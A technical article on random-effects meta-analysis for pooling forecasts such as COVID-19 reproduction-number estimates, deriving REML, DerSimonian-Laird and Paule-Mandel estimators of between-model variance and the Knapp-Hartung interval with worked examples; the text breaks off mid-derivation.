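# Random-effects pooling of model forecasts: REML estimates of between-model variance and the Knapp-Hartung interval

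## The random-effects model applied to a set of forecasts

Random-effects meta-analysis combines several estimates into one average with an interval around it. It is standard in medical research, where the estimates come from clinical trials of the same treatment in different hospitals and populations. Epidemiologists have also used it to combine several teams' forecasts of the same quantity, treating each forecast as though it were the result of one trial. The method separates the uncertainty reported for each forecast from the variance between models. Analysts usually estimate the between-model variance by restricted maximum likelihood (REML). Some also apply the Knapp-Hartung adjustment, which multiplies the variance of the average by a factor q that depends on the spread of the forecasts. Both choices affect the width of the interval, and the effect can be large when there are only a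 few models.

The usual reason for pooling is practical. During the COVID-19 pandemic, British academic groups sent the government weekly estimates of the reproduction number R, the average number of people one infected person infects. In *The Good of the Many* (2022), an article for the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, Veronica Bowman describes how her team at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory combined the outputs of between three and fifteen models into one estimate within hours. The team wanted a method that was simple to implement, made few assumptions and was already established, because nobody had time to review a new one. Meta-analysis seemed to fit best. Manley, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Combining models to generate a consensus effective reproduction number R*, give a reason more specific to R. Analysts can estimate a growth rate almost directly from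 the data, but R also depends on subjective assumptions, so it helps to include groups that make different ones.

Random-effects pooling gives an estimate of the mean, an interval for that mean, and an estimate of how much the models differ. Jung, Loo and colleagues (2024), in *Potential impact of annual vaccination with reformulated COVID-19 vaccines*, pooled eight teams' projections of the effects of annual vaccination in the United States over two years. For a fast-evolving virus and a recommendation that covered all eligible ages, they estimated 431,000 fewer hospitalisations than with no recommendation (95% confidence interval 264,000 to 598,000). They projected the number of hospitalisations itself without meta-analysis, by trimming the outermost values and then averaging the models' probability distributions week by week, which gives a range for the outcome. *Scenario Projections of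 COVID-19 Burden in the US, 2024-2025* (Loo, Jung and colleagues, 2025) uses each method for the same purpose, with nine teams. Outside epidemiology, *Systematic review of the uncertainty of coral reef futures under climate change* includes an exploratory meta-analysis of projections from different types of reef model.

### The model and its common-effect special case

Suppose k models forecast the same quantity. Write yᵢ for the forecast of model i and σᵢ for its standard error. The random-effects model has two levels:

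yᵢ = θᵢ + εᵢ, with εᵢ ~ N(0, σᵢ²)

θᵢ ~ N(θ, τ²)

Here θᵢ is the underlying value of model i, roughly what the model would forecast if the noise in its data and fitting averaged out. The error εᵢ is the difference between the submitted forecast yᵢ and θᵢ, and its variance σᵢ² is the within-model variance. The underlying values vary around a common mean θ with between-model variance τ². Together, these give yᵢ ~ N(θ, σᵢ² + τ²), so a forecast can differ from θ because of its error εᵢ or because θᵢ itself differs from θ.

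If τ² = 0, every θᵢ equals θ, and forecasts differ only through their own errors. This is the common-effect model. In *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009) accept this model for unflawed studies of the same physical constant but consider it untenable for most biomedical and social research, where populations and treatments vary.

Forecasts fall between these cases. All the models estimate one number, as with the physical constant, but they have different flaws. Higgins and colleagues write a study's underlying value as a true effect plus a bias, θᵢ = φᵢ + βᵢ. Among trials, φᵢ varies because patients vary, but it is the same for every model forecasting a single quantity. For such forecasts, all of τ² is therefore variation in the biases, and θ is the truth plus the average bias. Maishman, Schaap and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical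 methods used to combine the effective reproduction number, R(t)*, chose random effects because the UK models differed in approach and assumptions. Those differences are a good reason to expect τ² to be above zero, but not to expect the average bias to be zero.

### Weights, variance and the Wald interval

The pooled estimate is a weighted mean of the forecasts:

θ̂ = Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ

If the forecasts are independent, its variance is

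Var(θ̂) = Σwᵢ²(σᵢ² + τ²) / (Σwᵢ)²

Analysts of forecasts use one of two sets of weights, and substituting each into these formulas gives:

| | Weight wᵢ | Pooled estimate θ̂ | Var(θ̂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-variance weights | 1/(σᵢ² + τ²) | Σ[yᵢ/(σᵢ² + τ²)] / Σ[1/(σᵢ² + τ²)] | 1 / Σ[1/(σᵢ² + τ²)] |
| Equal weights | 1/k | (1/k) Σyᵢ | (1/k²) Σ(σᵢ² + τ²) |

Inverse-variance weights are the standard choice in medicine. When the variances are correct, these weights give the unbiased weighted mean with the smallest variance. Jackson and White (2018) make this point for the common-effect model in *When should meta-analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?*, and it also holds for the random-effects model if τ² is known.

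How much the choice between inverse-variance and equal weights matters depends on τ². Suppose one forecast is 0.8 with standard error 0.01 and another is 1.0 with standard error 0.1. If τ² = 0, inverse-variance weighting gives the first forecast a hundred times the weight of the second, and the pooled estimate is 0.802 with a standard error of 0.010. Equal weights give 0.900 with a standard error of 0.050. If τ² = 0.04, the inverse-variance estimate is 0.889, and the standard errors are 0.149 with inverse-variance weights and 0.150 with equal weights. When disagreement between the models dominates, the stated uncertainties hardly affect the weights, and equal weighting barely increases the standard error.

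The forecasters who pooled R chose equal weights because they did not trust the stated uncertainties. Manley and colleagues point out that models represent uncertainty in different ways, and that a more certain model is not necessarily more accurate. A narrow interval may mean that a team left something out. Equal weights stop such a model from dominating the mean, but its σᵢ² still enters the variance formula, so the pooled variance can be too small if most teams understate their uncertainty.

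The Wald interval is the simplest interval for θ:

θ̂ ± z √Var(θ̂)

where z is a quantile of the standard normal distribution, 1.96 for a 95% interval and 1.645 for a 90% interval. In practice the analyst puts an estimate of τ² into Var(θ̂) and then proceeds as if that estimate were the true value.

### What the interval is meant to contain

Coverage is the share of repetitions in which an interval contains the value it is meant to contain. A 95% interval should have coverage of 0.95; one with coverage of 0.85 misses three times as often as it should. Veroniki, Jackson and colleagues (2018), in *Methods to calculate uncertainty in the estimated overall effect size*, report that Wald intervals often have coverage well below the nominal level when k is small or τ² is large. The Wald interval relies on an approximation that needs many studies, and it ignores the uncertainty in the estimates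 of τ² and σᵢ².

For forecasts, a "repetition" means drawing a new set of k models from the same population, each with a new error, which is possible only in a simulation. Loo and colleagues could compare their projection intervals with the weekly deaths that followed, and found that the 95% intervals captured close to 95% of them. A confidence interval is meant to contain θ, which nobody observes, so its coverage cannot be checked this way.

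Under the random-effects model, a confidence interval for θ expresses uncertainty about the mean of the population of models, and it narrows as the number of pooled models, k, grows. A prediction interval is for the underlying value of one new model from that population, so it stays wide when τ² is large, no matter how large k is.

Higgins and colleagues show that two sets of studies can have the same pooled mean and confidence interval even when one set is far more heterogeneous. They took eight real trials with no detectable heterogeneity and constructed 80 artificial studies with the same pooled mean and standard error, but with effects that varied greatly in size and even in direction. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* identifies the convention of reporting only the mean and its confidence interval as a problem.

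### Assumptions carried over from clinical trials

Jackson and White list eight assumptions behind conventional meta-analysis, several of which follow from others. For forecasts, they reduce to unbiased estimates, known within-model variances and normal distributions. Pooling also assumes that the forecasts are independent and that the models resemble draws from a population. All five assumptions are less secure for forecasts than for trials, to varying degrees.

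The estimate yᵢ is unbiased if it equals θᵢ on average. Randomisation helps to secure this in a trial, but in a forecast it holds almost by definition, because θᵢ is whatever the model would give without noise. A badly wrong model can therefore still give an unbiased estimate of θᵢ. The pooled interval for θ is an interval for the truth only if the models' biases relative to the truth average to zero across the population of models. Higgins and colleagues repeat an older warning that treating systematic errors as independent with zero mean "deserves extreme caution".

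The assumption that the variances are known is a bigger problem. A trial's σᵢ² is estimated from a sample of patients, and a large sample estimates it well. Even for trials, *Study specific prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis* describes known within-study variances as probably the strongest of the model's assumptions. A forecast's σᵢ² depends on whether the modelling team decides that its interval should reflect noise in the data, uncertainty about parameters, doubts about the model's structure, or some mixture, so it is not a sampling error. Running the model on more data does not settle which of these to include. Manley and colleagues recommend that future exercises define this beforehand. Bowman observes that many of the UK models' stated uncertainties reflected the accuracy of the model, which was good, more than the accuracy of the estimate, which depended heavily on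 data and assumptions.

The analyst pooling the forecasts may also choose how to calculate each model's variance. In *Impact of SARS-CoV-2 vaccination of children ages 5–11 years*, which pooled nine teams' projections, each model's variance for the cumulative benefit was the sum of its variances at the separate time points. This assumes that weekly errors are uncorrelated, but an epidemic curve that is higher than expected one week tends to be higher than expected the next. If the errors were perfectly correlated over the roughly nineteen weeks, the true standard error would be more than four times as large. Jung and colleagues avoided this assumption by computing the variance of the cumulative totals directly from each team's simulated epidemics.

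The random-effects model assumes that the estimates are independent, though Jackson and White's table does not list this assumption separately. It needs little justification when trials enrol different patients, but forecasting models often share data, code or authors. Maishman and colleagues acknowledge that some of the UK models drew on similar data streams. In Bowman's words, a meta-analysis of linked studies "will borrow power where there is none". The variance formulas above contain no covariance terms, so an error common to several models makes θ̂ less certain without widening the interval.

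The population of models is harder to picture. Even for trials, Higgins and colleagues call the population an imaginary universe, and they prefer to rest the model on exchangeability, the judgement, made before seeing the results, that relabelling the studies would not change what one expects of them. Forecasters often know too much about their models to make that judgement. They may know that models based on hospital admissions tend to differ from models based on case counts, or that two entries are versions of the same program. Selection also matters, because the UK models came from groups that already advised the government, and a weekly meeting could exclude a model for a clear error or for behaviour that made no epidemiological sense. The exclusions may well have been right, but they left a panel chosen by experts, and it is not obvious which wider population its mean describes.

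The model assumes that both the errors and the θᵢ are normally distributed. The central limit theorem supports this for the errors in a large trial but offers little support for the θᵢ, in medicine or elsewhere, and forecasts can be skewed or fall into clusters according to the data behind them. Non-normality of the θᵢ is probably the least serious problem for the pooled mean. Jackson and White cite simulations in which likelihood-based methods such as REML performed well without normality, and they expect non-normality to affect the point estimate least and the prediction interval most. With only a few models, however, θ̂ itself may be far from normal when τ² has to be estimated, and the Wald interval is then inaccurate even if every other assumption is true.

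### Two small pools

Two invented data sets illustrate the later calculations. Each has four forecasts, all with a standard error of 0.1.

| | Forecasts | Mean | Standard deviation of the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool A | 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.183 |
| Pool B | 0.97, 0.99, 1.01, 1.03 | 1.0 | 0.026 |

Because the standard errors are equal, inverse-variance weighting gives every forecast the same weight, and intervals can differ only because of τ² or the way they are built. Under the common-effect model, the pooled estimate has a standard error of 0.1/√4 = 0.05 in both pools, and the 95% Wald interval runs from 0.902 to 1.098. That interval includes every forecast in Pool B and none in Pool A. If τ² were known to be 0.02, the standard error would rise to √(0.03/4) = 0.087 and the interval would run from 0.83 to 1.17.

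Four independent forecasts with τ² = 0 and accurate standard errors would scatter as widely as Pool A only about one time in fifty, and would agree as closely as Pool B about as rarely. The natural explanation for Pool A is a positive τ². No value of τ² explains Pool B well, because a variance cannot be negative. Pool B's close agreement may be luck, the teams may have overstated their uncertainty, or the four models may share most of their error. If they share most of their error, their agreement is little evidence that they are close to the truth.

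## Theory: estimating the variance between models

τ² is unknown, so analysts have to estimate it from the same k forecasts they are pooling. Essentially, they take the variation among the forecasts and subtract the variation that the within-model variances σᵢ² would produce by themselves. *Methods to estimate the between-study variance and its uncertainty in meta-analysis* (Veroniki, Jackson and colleagues, 2015) describes sixteen estimators. The four that matter here are DerSimonian-Laird, maximum likelihood, REML and Paule-Mandel.

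### The DerSimonian-Laird estimator

This estimator starts from Cochran's Q, a weighted sum of squared deviations from the common-effect estimate. Write aᵢ = 1/σᵢ² for the weights that apply when τ² = 0, and θ̂₀ = Σaᵢyᵢ/Σaᵢ for the resulting mean. Then

Q = Σaᵢ(yᵢ − θ̂₀)²

The expected value of Q is easier to find after rewriting it in terms of deviations from the true mean θ:

Q = Σaᵢ(yᵢ − θ)² − (Σaᵢ)(θ̂₀ − θ)²

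Each yᵢ has variance σᵢ² + τ², and aᵢσᵢ² = 1, so the first part has expected value k + τ²Σaᵢ. In the second part, the expected value of (θ̂₀ − θ)² is the variance of θ̂₀, which for independent forecasts is Σaᵢ²(σᵢ² + τ²)/(Σaᵢ)². Multiplying by Σaᵢ gives 1 + τ²Σaᵢ²/Σaᵢ. The difference between the two parts is

E(Q) = (k − 1) + τ²(Σaᵢ − Σaᵢ²/Σaᵢ)

If the models do not differ, Q averages k − 1. Any excess over k − 1 is, on average, proportional to τ². DerSimonian and Laird set Q equal to its expected value and solved for τ²:

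τ̂² = max(0, [Q − (k − 1)] / [Σaᵢ − Σaᵢ²/Σaᵢ])

The formula includes the maximum because Q can fall below k − 1 by chance, which would otherwise make the estimate negative. In Pool A (forecasts 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, each with standard error 0.1), every aᵢ is 100 and Q is 10, so the estimate is (10 − 3)/(400 − 100) = 0.0233. In Pool B (0.97, 0.99, 1.01 and 1.03, with the same standard errors), Q is 0.2. The same calculation gives −0.0093, which the analyst replaces with zero.

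The derivation does not need normal distributions, but it does need correct σᵢ² and independent forecasts. Bakbergenuly, Hoaglin and Kulinskaya (2019), in *Simulation study of estimating between-study variance and overall effect in meta-analyses*, point out that when the σᵢ² are estimated, k − 1 is an adequate value for the expected Q only with very large samples. If every forecasting team reports twice its true error variance, Q averages (k − 1)/2 when τ² = 0, and τ² must be substantial before that average reaches k − 1. An error common to all the models is worse, because it cancels out of every difference between forecasts and so does not affect Q.

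DerSimonian-Laird remains the most widely used estimator, according to *From Five-Number Summary to Absolute Heterogeneity*, a review of methods for continuous outcomes. The estimator is popular largely because it is convenient. In *Evidence synthesis in probabilistic extreme event attribution*, Haufs, Bücher and Schröter (2026) pool climate-model estimates of how warming has changed extreme weather. They acknowledge that REML often has less small-sample bias, but use DerSimonian-Laird to pool several parameters at once because it needs no iteration and makes fewer modelling assumptions.

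### Maximum likelihood and the term REML adds

If the forecasts are normally distributed with mean θ and variances σᵢ² + τ², their log-likelihood is, apart from a constant,

ℓ(θ, τ²) = −½ Σ ln(σᵢ² + τ²) − ½ Σ (yᵢ − θ)²/(σᵢ² + τ²)

Maximum likelihood chooses the θ and τ² that maximize this expression. The first sum favours a small τ², and the second favours a τ² large enough to account for the deviations. For any τ², the maximizing θ is the inverse-variance mean θ̂, with weights wᵢ = 1/(σᵢ² + τ²).

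The trouble is that θ̂ comes from the same forecasts. It is the value that makes the weighted sum of squares as small as possible, so the forecasts lie closer to θ̂ than to the true θ. With the correct weights, the average size of a squared residual is

E(yᵢ − θ̂)² = σᵢ² + τ² − 1/Σwᵢ

Every squared residual is therefore too small on average by 1/Σwᵢ, the variance of θ̂. Maximum likelihood does not correct for this, so it tends to underestimate τ². Dividing by k in the ordinary sample variance causes the same bias, which is why statisticians divide by k − 1.

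REML deals with it by removing θ from the likelihood before estimating τ². One way to do that is to integrate over θ. The weighted sum of squares splits into two parts,

Σwᵢ(yᵢ − θ)² = Σwᵢ(yᵢ − θ̂)² + (Σwᵢ)(θ − θ̂)²

and only the last part contains θ. Integrating exp[−½(Σwᵢ)(θ − θ̂)²] over all values of θ gives √(2π/Σwᵢ). Taking logarithms and dropping constants leaves

ℓ_R(τ²) = −½ Σ ln(σᵢ² + τ²) − ½ Σ (yᵢ − θ̂)²/(σᵢ² + τ²) − ½ ln Σ 1/(σᵢ² + τ²)

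The first two terms are the ordinary log-likelihood with θ̂ in place of θ. The added last term equals ½ ln Var(θ̂), because Σ 1/(σᵢ² + τ²) is the reciprocal of Var(θ̂). It grows with τ², so it moves the maximum to a higher τ². Up to a constant, the whole function is also the log-likelihood of the differences between the forecasts, which do not depend on θ.

REML corrects the estimate of τ² but does not by itself correct the interval for the mean. *Random-effects meta-analysis via generalized linear mixed models* (2025) notes that with few studies, the variance of the pooled estimate also tends to be underestimated.

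### The REML algorithm

At the maximum of ℓ_R, its derivative with respect to τ² is zero:

Σwᵢ²(yᵢ − θ̂)² − Σwᵢ + Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ = 0

The mean θ̂ changes with τ² too, but because it already minimises the weighted sum of squares, a small change in it has no first-order effect. Writing Σwᵢ as Σwᵢ²(σᵢ² + τ²) and solving for the τ² inside the bracket gives

τ² = Σwᵢ²[(yᵢ − θ̂)² − σᵢ²]/Σwᵢ² + 1/Σwᵢ

The fraction is a weighted average of the squared residuals minus the within-model variances. The final term, 1/Σwᵢ, adds back exactly the amount by which the squared residuals are too small. Without this term, the equation gives the maximum likelihood estimate.

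Because the weights and θ̂ depend on τ², the right-hand side contains the unknown as well, and the solution needs iteration:

1. Choose a starting value for τ², such as zero or the DerSimonian-Laird estimate.
2. Calculate the weights wᵢ = 1/(σᵢ² + τ²).
3. Calculate the mean θ̂ = Σwᵢyᵢ/Σwᵢ.
4. Calculate a new τ² from the equation above.
5. If the new τ² is negative, replace it with zero.
6. Return to step 2, and stop when τ² no longer changes.

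With the between-model variance starting at zero, Pool A's weights are all 100 and its mean is 1.0. The average squared residual is 0.025, so the first update is 0.025 − 0.01 + 0.0025 = 0.0175. The next updates are 0.0219, 0.0230 and 0.0232, settling at 0.0233. Maximum likelihood omits the last term of the update and gives 0.015. For Pool B, the first update is 0.0005 − 0.01 + 0.0025 = −0.007. Step 5 sets this to zero, and the next round gives zero again.

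Software often uses a faster method. The simulations in Langan, Higgins and colleagues (2018), *A comparison of heterogeneity variance estimators in simulated random-effects meta-analyses*, used Fisher scoring, which sets the size of each step from the expected curvature of the likelihood. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) searches for the point where the derivative of ℓ_R crosses zero and, if that fails, maximises ℓ_R directly over τ² ≥ 0.

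Veroniki and colleagues explain that iterative methods can fail to converge when the likelihood is nearly flat, which is more likely when k is small. *Evaluating the properties of the fragility index of meta-analyses* warns that REML can leave missing estimates for this reason, so such a fallback is useful. The problem is in the algorithm and is easy to avoid. For a single quantity, ℓ_R depends only on τ², so an analyst can calculate it on a fine grid of τ² values and take the value where ℓ_R is highest.

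### Paule-Mandel, and the case of equal variances

Robert Paule and John Mandel worked on consensus values, meaning single values agreed from several sources of measurement. Paule and Mandel (1989), in *Consensus Values, Regressions, and Weighting Factors*, describe an iterative procedure and outline a proof that it converges. It uses a version of Q whose weights include τ²:

Q(τ²) = Σwᵢ(yᵢ − θ̂)²

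At the true τ², Q(τ²) has expected value k − 1, whether or not the distributions are normal. The Paule-Mandel estimate is the τ² at which Q(τ²) equals k − 1. As Haufs and colleagues note, Q(τ²) falls as τ² rises, so there is at most one such value. If Q(0) is below k − 1, the estimate is zero. Since Q(0) is Cochran's Q, Paule-Mandel and DerSimonian-Laird give zero for the same sets of forecasts.

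The differences between the estimators largely disappear when every model has the same within-model variance σ². All the weights are then equal, θ̂ is the plain mean, and the sum of squared residuals is (k − 1)S², where S² is the sample variance of the forecasts. Before truncation:

- **DerSimonian-Laird:** Q = (k − 1)S²/σ², and the denominator is (k − 1)/σ², so τ̂² = S² − σ².
- **Paule-Mandel:** (k − 1)S²/(σ² + τ²) = k − 1, so τ̂² = S² − σ².
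- **REML:** τ² = (k − 1)S²/k − σ² + (σ² + τ²)/k, so τ̂² = S² − σ².
- **Maximum likelihood:** τ̂² = (k − 1)S²/k − σ².

The REML, DerSimonian-Laird and Paule-Mandel estimates of τ² all become max(0, S² − σ²). Before truncation at zero, these estimates are unbiased because S² has expected value σ² + τ², while the maximum likelihood estimate is too low by (σ² + τ²)/k on average. If τ² = σ², this bias is half of τ² with four models and a sixth of τ² with twelve.

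The reasons to use REML are that maximum likelihood is biased and that some pools combine forecasts of unequal precision. If all the teams state about the same uncertainty, switching from DerSimonian-Laird to REML will change the results very little.

When the stated variances are equal and S² is greater than σ², σ² + τ̂² equals S², so the estimated variance of the pooled mean is S²/k, whatever σ² the teams stated. In Pool A this gives a standard error of 0.091 and a 95% Wald interval from 0.82 to 1.18. If the teams had all stated a standard error of 0.05 instead of 0.1, τ̂² would be larger and the interval would be the same. When σ² exceeds S², as in Pool B, τ̂² is zero and the variance of the mean is σ²/k, which depends on the stated uncertainty.

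### Unequal variances

When the σᵢ² differ, the estimators can give different results because they weight the squared residuals differently. DerSimonian-Laird uses 1/σᵢ², Paule-Mandel uses wᵢ, and REML uses wᵢ². A simpler estimator, which Veroniki and colleagues attribute to Hedges and Olkin, subtracts the average σᵢ² from S² and so gives every forecast the same weight.

REML's weights of wᵢ² are a good choice because they weight each squared deviation in inverse proportion to its variance. A squared deviation from the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1/wᵢ has variance 2/wᵢ². DerSimonian-Laird weights can be far from this when τ² is large, since the wᵢ are then nearly equal while the 1/σᵢ² may still differ a hundredfold. This is consistent with the finding Veroniki and colleagues report that DerSimonian-Laird is inefficient when studies differ in size and τ² is large.

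*Viechtbauer (2005)*, a documentation page for the R meta-analysis package metafor, shows how far the estimates can diverge on real data. It applies several estimators to two sets of studies of open versus traditional schooling, one on creativity and one on self-concept. The table below includes these results and those for Pool A, first unchanged and then with the stated standard error of the model that forecast 0.8 reduced from 0.1 to 0.02.

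| Estimate of τ² | Creativity (k = 10) | Self-concept (k = 18) | Pool A | Pool A, one narrow model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges-Olkin | 0.148 | 0.000 | 0.0233 | 0.0257 |
| Paule-Mandel | 0.192 | 0.010 | 0.0233 | 0.0276 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.197 | 0.013 | 0.0150 | 0.0209 |
| REML | 0.223 | 0.016 | 0.0233 | 0.0293 |
| DerSimonian-Laird | 0.277 | 0.013 | 0.0233 | 0.0372 |

In the creativity data, the most precise study also had the lowest result, far below the rest. The more weight an estimator gives to precise studies, the higher its estimate of heterogeneity in those data. In the self-concept data, an analyst could report no heterogeneity or a moderate amount, depending on the estimator.

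The altered Pool A is closer to what can go wrong with forecasts. The forecasts are the same, but one team claims five times the precision. This raises the DerSimonian-Laird estimate by more than half and the REML estimate by about a quarter. Some increase is right if the claim is true, because there is less within-model variance to subtract, but the Hedges-Olkin estimate shows that this accounts for a rise of only a tenth. The rest comes from giving more weight to an outlying forecast.

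Equal weights for the mean do not remove this influence, because REML still uses inverse-variance weights to estimate τ². An analyst who distrusts the stated uncertainties altogether could combine equal weights with the Hedges-Olkin estimator. The estimated variance of the pooled mean is then S²/k whenever the estimate of τ² is positive, even if the σᵢ² differ. However, the Hedges-Olkin estimate of τ² is noisier than the REML estimate when the stated uncertainties are informative.

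### How little four forecasts reveal about τ²

Based on their simulations, Langan and colleagues recommend REML, but they also warn against relying on any estimate of τ² from a few studies to measure heterogeneity. With so few studies, the interval for τ² is usually wide.

The Q-profile method builds a confidence interval for τ² from Q(τ²). *Paule-Mandel estimators for network meta-analysis with random inconsistency effects* explains that Q(τ²) is a pivot, a function of the unknown τ² whose distribution at the true value does not depend on any unknown. That distribution is chi-square with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Van Aert, van Assen and Viechtbauer (2019), in *Statistical properties of methods based on the Q-statistic*, show how to get a 95% interval from this. The lower limit is the τ² at which Q(τ²) equals the 97.5th percentile of that distribution, and the upper limit is the τ² at which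 it equals the 2.5th percentile. If Q(0) is below the 97.5th percentile, the lower limit is zero.

In Pool A, Q(τ²) = 0.1/(0.01 + τ²), and with three degrees of freedom the percentiles are 9.35 and 0.216. The limits are therefore

- **lower:** 0.1/9.35 − 0.01 = 0.0007
- **upper:** 0.1/0.216 − 0.01 = 0.45

The upper limit is about 650 times the lower one. At the lower limit, τ is 0.026, and 95% of the models' underlying values would lie within about 0.05 of their mean. At the upper limit, τ is 0.67, and with a mean of 1, 95% of the values would lie between about −0.3 and 2.3. The REML estimate of τ² is 0.0233, but four forecasts are too few to rule out either close agreement between the models or wide disagreement.

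Adding models narrows the interval, but slowly. Twelve forecasts with the same sample variance and standard errors as Pool A would give an interval from 0.007 to 0.086. Van Aert and colleagues apply the method to 96 studies of handedness and eye dominance, and the interval still runs from 0.27 to 0.67.

These intervals have exactly 95% coverage only if the estimates are unbiased and independent, the distributions are normal and the σᵢ² are known. In van Aert and colleagues' simulations with odds ratios, coverage could fall well below 95% when the individual studies were small. The σᵢ² are less well known for forecasts than for trials, so even the wide interval for Pool A may be too narrow.

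The method gives no interval for Pool B. Q(0) is 0.2, already below 0.216, so every τ² ≥ 0 lies outside the limits. Veroniki and colleagues relay a suggestion to report such a result as an interval from zero to zero, which would mean either that the data are highly homogeneous or that the method has failed.

### I² and the stated uncertainties

Many analysts report I² alongside τ². It is the estimated percentage of the variation among the estimates that comes from differences between studies, or here between models, and not from their own errors. There are two common formulas:

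I² = max(0, [Q − (k − 1)]/Q)  or  I² = τ̂²/(τ̂² + s²)

where s² = (k − 1)/(Σaᵢ − Σaᵢ²/Σaᵢ) is a typical within-model variance. They agree exactly when τ̂² is the DerSimonian-Laird estimate. With another estimator they can differ, and so can the software: according to *meta package*, the documentation of another R package, meta uses the formula with Q by default and metafor the one with τ̂². In the self-concept data, metafor's I² is 0% with the Hedges-Olkin estimator, 28% with DerSimonian-Laird and 32% with REML.

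In Pool A, I² is 70%. It is as uncertain as τ², since the Q-profile limits for τ² correspond to I² values of about 7% and 98%.

I² compares the models' disagreement with the uncertainty the teams stated, so it can change without any forecast changing, and a high I² does not mean that the models are far apart. The forecasts in Pool B differ by at most 0.06, and their I² is zero. If each team had stated a standard error of 0.01, the same forecasts would have an I² of 85%. τ is a better guide to how much the models differ in practice, because it is in the units of the forecast.

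### When the estimate is zero

With equal within-model variances, the REML estimate is zero whenever S² ≤ σ². Since (k − 1)S²/(σ² + τ²) follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, the probability of a zero estimate is

P(τ̂² = 0) = P(χ²ₖ₋₁ ≤ (k − 1)σ²/(σ² + τ²))

It depends only on the number of models and on the ratio of τ² to σ²:

| True τ² | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 12 |
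|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 61% | 57% | 56% |
| σ²/2 | 59% | 43% | 30% | 23% |
| σ² | 52% | 32% | 16% | 10% |
| 2σ² | 44% | 20% | 6% | 2% |

When the between-model variance τ² equals the forecasts' own error variance, the REML estimate of τ² from four forecasts is zero about a third of the time, and the maximum likelihood estimate is zero 43% of the time. *Meta-analysis of few small studies in orphan diseases* (Friede, Röver and colleagues, 2015) reports the same pattern with unequal variances, based on 10,000 simulated meta-analyses for each combination of τ² and three, five or ten studies. With few studies and a small to moderate τ², a substantial share of the estimates were zero. DerSimonian-Laird, REML and Paule-Mandel differed little in how often this happened, so switching between them does little to solve the problem.

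The table also shows that a zero estimate is weak evidence that τ² = 0. With four models, a zero estimate is only about twice as likely when τ² = 0 (61%) as when τ² = σ² (32%). Someone who thought the two values equally plausible beforehand should still give τ² = σ² a probability of about one in three afterwards. With twelve models, a zero estimate is nearly six times as likely when τ² = 0, which is stronger evidence but not conclusive. A non-significant test result is also weak evidence that τ² = 0. The standard test rejects τ² = 0 when Q is above the 95th percentile of its chi-square distribution, which happens only about 27% of the time with four models and τ² = σ².

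Replacing negative estimates with zero also biases τ̂² upward, as Veroniki and colleagues note. Before truncation, the estimates are right on average because the negative ones help offset those that are too high. With four models and τ² = σ², the average after truncation is about 1.14 times the true value, and the average of the positive estimates alone is about 1.7 times the true value. An analyst who pools a small panel every week should expect τ̂² to move between zero and positive values that are too large on average, even if the disagreement between the models never changes.

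If an estimate of zero is taken as the true between-model variance, the analysis becomes a common-effect analysis, in which one model with a narrow interval can dominate the pooled mean.

Huang, Röver and Friede (2025), in *Utilizing subgroup information in random-effects meta-analysis of few studies*, discuss six trials of a class of diabetes drugs. The estimated τ² was zero, and the pooled result was a 16% lower risk of dangerously high blood potassium, with a 95% interval for the hazard ratio from 0.76 to 0.93. They question how well that conclusion would hold if the trials did differ. The published results of the six trials give a Q-profile interval for τ² from zero to about 0.054 on the log scale. At that upper limit and a mean hazard ratio of 0.84, the underlying ratios in 95% of trials would range from about 0.53 to 1.32, so the drugs would raise the risk in some trials.

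Some estimators are always positive, but they do not supply the information that the data lack. One variant of DerSimonian-Laird replaces a zero with a small constant, originally 0.01. That constant suits log odds ratios. For a reproduction number it would mean a standard deviation of 0.1 between models, and for a forecast of hospital admissions it would be negligible. Hartung and Makambi's estimator, which rescales Q to keep the result positive, gives about 0.00002 for the four forecasts in Pool B. The constant would give 0.01, roughly 500 times as much.

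## Theory: how the Knapp-Hartung adjustment sets the interval

With only a few models, the REML estimate of τ² is unreliable, and the Wald interval does not account for this. The Knapp-Hartung interval has the same centre as the Wald interval and differs only in width, so it does not correct a biased mean.

### Two faults of the Wald interval

The half-width of a Wald interval is a normal quantile multiplied by a standard error, and both are at fault.

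The normal quantile, 1.96 for a 95% interval, is correct only if the standard error is known. When the analyst estimates the standard error from the same few forecasts, the estimate is sometimes much too small, and an ordinary error in θ̂ is then very large relative to it. The ratio of the error to the estimated standard error therefore has heavier tails than a normal distribution.

The standard error is the square root of 1/Σwᵢ, where the weights wᵢ depend on τ̂². In *Alternative Test Procedures and Confidence Intervals on the Common Mean*, Hartung and Makambi point out two problems with using this formula with estimated variances in a common-effect model, and the same reasoning applies to τ̂². Estimated weights are not quite the best weights, so θ̂ varies more than the formula implies. The formula is also concave in the variances, so variance estimates that are right on average give a variance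 for θ̂ that is too small on average.

With few models, the larger problem is that the standard error depends on a very noisy estimate of the between-model variance τ². If four models each have within-model variance σ² equal to τ², and REML estimates τ² as zero, the analyst reports half the true variance of the pooled mean.

### The scaling factor q

The Knapp-Hartung adjustment changes both the quantile and the variance. It starts from the scaling factor

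q = Σwᵢ(yᵢ − θ̂)² / (k − 1), with wᵢ = 1/(σᵢ² + τ̂²)

and the interval is

θ̂ ± t √(q Var(θ̂))

where t is a quantile of the t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The factor q compares the observed spread of the forecasts with the spread expected from σᵢ² + τ̂². It is above 1 if the forecasts differ more than expected and below 1 if they differ less.

The Paule-Mandel estimator chooses τ² so that the numerator of q, Q(τ²), equals k − 1, which makes q exactly 1 whenever τ̂² is positive. With REML, q can be above or below 1. *A new justification of the Hartung‐Knapp method for random‐effects meta‐analysis* (van Aert and Jackson, 2019) reports a q of 0.896 for the ten studies of schooling and creativity described earlier. The adjustment reduces the standard error from 0.176 to 0.167, but the 95% interval still widens from (−0.10, 0.59) to (−0.13, 0.62), because the t quantile for ten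 studies is 2.26, compared with 1.96 for the normal distribution.

The t distribution follows from a short argument. Suppose that the weights are the true ones, and write zᵢ = √wᵢ(yᵢ − θ). The zᵢ are then independent standard normal variables, and the sum of squares splits as it did in the derivation of REML:

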